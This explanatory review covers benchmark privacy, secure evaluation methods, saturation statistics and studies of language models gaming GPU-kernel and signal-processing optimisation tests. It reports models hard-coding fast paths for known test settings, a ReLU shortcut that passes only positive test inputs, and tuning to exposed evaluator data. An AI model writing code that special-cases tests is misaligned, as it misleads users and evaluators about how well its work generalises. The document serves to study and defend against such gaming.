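First Proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. This guarantees that a solution exists, but the proofs are in ordinary language, so experts have to grade the submissions from every new system. In the second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, and at least one system passed on 7 of the 10 problems.

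### Keeping both the model and the questions private

An evaluator could keep its questions from a model's maker by running the model on the evaluator's own computers, but few companies will hand over a model that was very expensive to train. Engineers have proposed two ways to run a test while keeping both the questions and the model secret.

One approach is to use a processor that keeps part of its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The processor also produces a signed statement of which program it is running. The company and the evaluator first agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score. They check the statement, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted questions. In 2025 researchers built a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model, in this kind of hardware. Both sides still have to trust the processor's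 maker and be sure that the agreed program has no flaws.

The other method, secure multiparty computation, relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. It splits each secret number at random between two or more computers. For example, one computer might hold 100 and another −93, which add up to 7, but neither number alone reveals anything about the 7. To add two hidden numbers, each computer adds the parts it holds. To multiply them, the computers have to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token it writes. In 2023 researchers ran a model with 7 billion parameters this way, and each token took about five minutes. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days, and the leading models are far larger and often write much longer answers.

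Protected hardware is therefore the more practical choice for now. Neither method stops the returned scores from revealing information about the test, and neither would have found the errors in FrontierMath, because running a test securely does not correct a wrong answer key.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML, 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks to see which become saturated, meaning that they can no longer distinguish the best models. They found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that benchmark creators should not rely on private test sets alone for long-term protection.

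For each benchmark, they compared the best model's score with that of the fifth best. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−(d/SE)²),

where d is the difference between the two scores and SE is its standard error. The index is 1 if the scores are equal, and close to 0 if the difference is much larger than chance would explain. They counted a benchmark as saturated if the index was at least 0.7, which was true of 29 of the 60.

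Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if all four had been unsaturated, the best possible result for privacy, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Since 31 of the 60 were unsaturated, four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index itself, which contains more information than a yes/no count, but four benchmarks are still a very small sample. The study therefore does not establish whether privacy helps.

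The number of saturated benchmarks also depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To keep a few huge test sets from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so MATH-500 is treated as having about 22 questions instead of 500. The top five models on it scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, or "very high" saturation. With all 500 questions, the index would be 0.14, or "low". When the researchers repeated the calculation with the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the comparison of public and private benchmarks is more robust than the count of saturated ones.

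Saturation is also different from overfitting. If five companies build models that can really do school arithmetic, all five will score close to 100% on a new hidden test, and the index will be high although nobody has overfitted. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can be a sign of real success. But they found that older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and they suggest that repeated exposure to a fixed test leads developers to optimise for it. Better models would produce the same pattern, since older benchmarks were usually designed to challenge weaker models. The trend with age was also not statistically significant on its own, though age was one of the most consistent predictors when they analysed all the factors together.

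The index can be high even when every model scores near zero. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best score was 0.50%. If the fifth-best model had scored zero on 100 tasks, the index would have been about 0.95. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when scores are near its ceiling, and use "stagnation" for scores that are merely similar. But they use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the index does not distinguish saturation from stagnation.

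Hidden benchmarks do become saturated. In September 2026 GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes its figures from Epoch AI. To test whether secrecy reduces overfitting, someone would have to split a new benchmark at random and publish only one half. If later models scored higher on the published half, the difference would measure how much overfitting secrecy had prevented.

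## GPU programs written by language models that fit only the measured cases

Falkenauer complained in 1998 about people who shape a method to one set of benchmark problems. Some programs written by language models have the same fault. The most detailed evidence comes from programs for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of small calculations at once. It is easy to measure such a program's speed and check its answers, and anyone can read the code to see why it is fast.

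### The search loop

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gave language models a working GPU program for each task and had them make it faster. Each task had a few known settings, usually three, such as three sizes of input. Every round of the search had four steps:

1. The model received the task description, the best program so far and the results of the previous attempt.
2. It wrote a new program.
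3. A test harness ran the program on the known settings, timed it and checked its answers.
4. If the new program scored higher than the best one so far, it took its place.

After 10 to 15 rounds, the harness ran the final program on one hidden setting that had played no part in the search.

The harness measured a program's speed on each setting as a share of the highest speed the hardware allows. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, or zero if any answer was wrong. For example, shares of 10%, 20% and 40% give a score of 20%. Doubling any one of them raises the score by 26%, so a model can concentrate on whichever setting is easiest to speed up.

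Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each attempted 22 tasks, ten in scientific computing, from a suite that Gallego introduced in *Metal-Sci* (2026), and 12 in cryptography. Of the 66 runs, 65 finished. Nobody told the models to game the test, and the task descriptions required programs that worked for any setting. But the models knew the scoring rule and saw the result for each known setting, labeled by name.

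### How the programs failed

In 53 runs the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the known settings, which Gallego counts as a win. Sixteen of these wins (30%) did not carry over to the hidden setting, where the program gave a wrong answer or was less than 5% faster than the starting program. Two of the 16 gave wrong answers, four ran at about the starting speed, and ten were slower. Eight of those ten were 3% to 12% slower, but one lost about two-thirds of the starting speed and another about three-quarters.

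The table gives an example of each kind of failure. Speeds are multiples of the starting program's speed.

| Kind of failure | Programs | Example | Known settings | Hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path for the known settings | 9 | Opus 4.7 on a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer on the hidden setting | 2 | Opus 4.7 on random sampling | 10.6 | Wrong |
| Strategy tuned to the known data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on sorting points into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |
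| No room to improve | 2 | Opus 4.7 on simulating waves | 1.26 | 1.00 |

In the cryptographic proof task, a parameter called the degree was 2 in every known setting and 3 in the hidden one. Opus 4.7 wrote a highly optimised path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slow general path for other degrees. The task description forbade hard-coding such values. The program technically complied because it read the degree from its input and then checked whether it was 2.

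A program can favour the known settings without any such check. In a multiplication task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use small lookup tables, which made the program 2.10 times as fast. The known settings needed three copies of the routine in each thread (one of the GPU's parallel streams of work), while the hidden setting needed 15. With 15 copies, the tables no longer fitted in the chip's fastest storage, and the program ran at 0.34 times the starting speed. Opus 4.7 never mentioned the hidden setting in ten rounds of reasoning, so the slowdown looks more like an unnoticed side effect than a trick.

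The sampling program had to work in any number of dimensions. The known settings had 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and Opus 4.7 wrote a separate version for each. Its program sent all other cases to the version for 32, which gave wrong results for the hidden setting of 24. The other wrong answer came from an ordinary bug in Gemini 3.1 Pro's code for a number system that only the hidden setting used. One constant was slightly wrong, and the search never ran that code. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its program was 27 times as fast as the starting program on the hidden setting.

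In the bucket task, the known data spread points evenly over many buckets, but the hidden data sent about 38% of them to a single bucket. Gemini's program assigned each bucket to one thread, so the thread with the fullest bucket had far more work than the others. Opus 4.7's program had a similar problem, and its speed fell from 8.36 times the starting speed to 1.18 times. Gallego counts this as a success because it is above 1.05, so the 30% figure leaves out some programs that lost most of their advantage.

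The figure also includes two harmless cases. In the wave task, the starting program already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the hidden setting, so no program could have been much faster. Without these two cases, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed.

In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, AI research agents overfit little under ordinary instructions. The GPU programs likely overfit more because a program can detect each of three known settings, whereas the agents were scored on many examples they could not see.

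### When is a fast path legitimate?

Engineers often write GPU code for one input size because such code runs faster. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) defend this practice in *KernelBench-Verified*. In one example, GPT-5.5 fixed the length of a loop at 64, the number of channels in the test. The compiler could then plan the whole loop in advance, and the program ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard library it was meant to beat.

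They treat shortcuts that depend on the values in the test data differently. One problem asked for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive or zero, so GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged whenever it had the same shape as the test inputs. The program appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, but it would give wrong answers on any negative number.

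In Whiteson and colleagues' terms, a program written for one size is well fitted if its users need only that size. Gallego's task descriptions explicitly asked for general programs, so programs that neglected the other settings were overfitted. A customer with a fixed workload might still prefer the specialised program.

The ReLU example also raises doubt about Gallego's conclusion that selection pressure alone produces the gaming. The models in *KernelBench-Verified* wrote their programs in a single step, without feedback, but their prompt included the code that generated the test inputs, so knowing the test cases can be enough to cause it. Gallego's models also knew the measured settings, and the experiment did not test the same search with models that could not tell which settings counted.

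### Programs that passed because the description disclosed the setting

Three of the 12 cryptography descriptions revealed the hidden setting by mistake. One, for a family of hash functions, named SHAKE128 as the variant in the hidden test and listed its parameters. Gemini's program checked for exactly those parameters and ran a section labelled "SHAKE128 Fast Path". The program was 10.4 times as fast as the starting program on the known settings and 15.7 times as fast on the hidden one.

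Four programs passed the hidden test with code written for a disclosed setting. Gallego counted them as successes in the 30% figure, although their results are poor evidence of how they would perform on an undisclosed setting.

To measure the effect of disclosing the hidden setting, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting removed from it. With the original descriptions, four of the nine programs contained a section written for the hidden setting. Without disclosure, none of those four model-and-task pairs produced one. GPT-5.5 produced one on another task, where the hidden setting was a 32-byte width from a published standard, but it optimised the other widths too. This is good evidence that disclosure caused the special sections, especially since the more obscure parameters never appeared unless the description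 gave them.

Disclosure did not raise the overall pass rate, since seven of nine programs passed with it and eight of nine without it. In the hash function task, the hidden variant uses the same core calculation as the known one, so general programs were also more than ten times as fast as the starting program.

Gallego emphasises a task where the hidden setting changed the arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the starting speed with disclosure and 0.68 times without it. But the other two models did better without disclosure. Gemini's program went from 0.54 to 2.17 times the starting speed, and Opus 4.7 went from a wrong answer to 2.29 times. Each combination was run only once, so GPT-5.5's drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

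### Knowing the task and knowing the test cases

Access to the evaluator's code can reveal the entire test, not just the one hidden setting that a description can disclose. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that could read this code with systems that could not. Each system had to write a program that removes noise from a signal, and the evaluator scored each program on five fixed signals.

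The researchers tested their own system, EvoTrias, and an earlier one, CORAL, with one or four AI agents. In the exposed condition, the prompts pointed the agents to the evaluator's code. In the protected condition, the software blocked access to it. The researchers then scored the finished programs on 25 new signals of the same five kinds, and on 20 signals that included five more kinds and other types of noise. Each figure in the table is the average of three runs.

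| System | Evaluator's code | Original signals | New signals, same kinds | New signals, wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

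Seeing the code raised the score on the original signals by 0.093 on average. On new signals of the same kinds, it raised the scores of all three systems, by 0.052 on average. On the wider range, it raised the score of CORAL with one agent by 0.066 and lowered the scores of the other two systems by 0.020 each.

The evaluator's code contains both the scoring rule and the five test signals. Knowing the scoring rule, including how it weighs smoothness against delay, helps a designer with any signal, while knowing the test signals helps only with signals like them. One exposed CORAL program used both. It classified each signal as one of the five kinds and applied a filter tuned for that kind, using the evaluator's fixed signals for the tuning, according to its comments. It scored 0.809 on the original signals, 0.784 on new ones of the same kinds and 0.688 on the wider range. Much of this program's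 design would be good if users only ever had those five kinds of signal.

The experiment gave the agents the exact scoring code and the signals together, so it cannot separate their effects. A third condition with only the scoring code would do so. The two losses of 0.020 are also small for averages of three runs. In another experiment in the same paper, EvoTrias averaged 0.760 on the original signals with a protected evaluator, compared with 0.733 here, a difference of 0.027. The advantage shrank from the original signals to the wider range in all three systems, which is more convincing evidence.

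Protecting the test case matters much less when it is the whole task. Ai and colleagues also asked for the best way to pack 26 circles into a square. Access to the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%, because a good packing of those circles is what the task requires.

### Designing a hidden test

Test designers need to choose a hidden setting that a model cannot guess, as well as check that the description does not reveal it. In a simulation of magnetism, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for grids of 256, 1,024 and 2,048 squares a side. The hidden grid had 1,536 squares a side, which is not a power of two, so the program fell back on slower code. If the designers draw the hidden size at random from 100,000 values, a program with special code for ten of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering it.

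Testing at a random size does not reveal a strategy tuned to the data, like the one in the bucket task, so some hidden tests should change the data instead. Hidden tests need to measure speed as well as correctness, because eight of the nine programs with a fast path gave correct answers on the hidden setting but ran slower than the starting program.

Searching a program's code for checks on particular settings takes little effort and catches many special cases, but it would have missed the multiplication routine, which contained no such check.

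Returning less information during the search may not be enough. Gallego proved that a designer can inflate a score by learning only which of two programs did better. Suppose that a test consists of N settings drawn at random from m equally common kinds, and that a program can recognise each kind. The designer puts the kinds in pairs. For each pair, it compares a neutral program with one that scores σ points higher on one kind and σ points lower on the other. The result reveals which kind is more common in the test. The final program does better on the more common kind in every pair and equally worse on the other, so its true average is unchanged. But if m is at most a quarter of N, its measured score rises on average by at least

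(σ/8) · √(m/N).

With 12 kinds, 48 settings and σ = 50 points, this is about 3 points after six comparisons. In simulations, the rise was about 14 points.

Even a good hidden test can miss some shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues checked programs on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, the last of which exposes the ReLU shortcut. They then had two language models review the 453 programs that passed and were faster than PyTorch, and confirmed four remaining shortcuts. One program, from Kimi K2.6, matched numbers with the wrong labels before averaging the errors. Because the numbers and labels were random, the average was still almost right on all four sets of inputs. Data with a real relationship between numbers and labels would probably have exposed the mistake.

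### How far the evidence goes

In the main experiment, Gallego ran each model only once on each task. If the 53 wins are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 20% to 44%. The true uncertainty is larger because the three models worked on the same tasks, and the rate would also change with different tasks or hidden settings.

The causes of the failures are less certain than the speeds. A language model labeled the cause of each failure, and people reviewed its labels. A second model gave the same label for 15 of 21 programs. Of the three failures attributed to tuning on the known data, it labeled two as harmless noise.

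All of Gallego's runs used Apple's M1 Pro chip, but results on NVIDIA chips suggest that the problem is not specific to Apple's. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar search in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* and then tested the programs on new input shapes. Programs for two simple operations became slower relative to the standard library, while a program for a larger part of a neural network kept its speed advantage.

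Each task had only one hidden setting, which sometimes changed several things at once. In the cryptographic proof task, it changed both the degree and the number system. When Gallego repeated Opus 4.7's run, the new program had no special path for degree 2, yet it ran at almost the same speed on the hidden setting as the first run's program, 0.89 times the speed of the starting program. Further tests traced the new program's slowdown to the number system, so the special path may not have been the main reason the first run's program was slow. Separate hidden tests for the degree and the number system would have shown whether it was.
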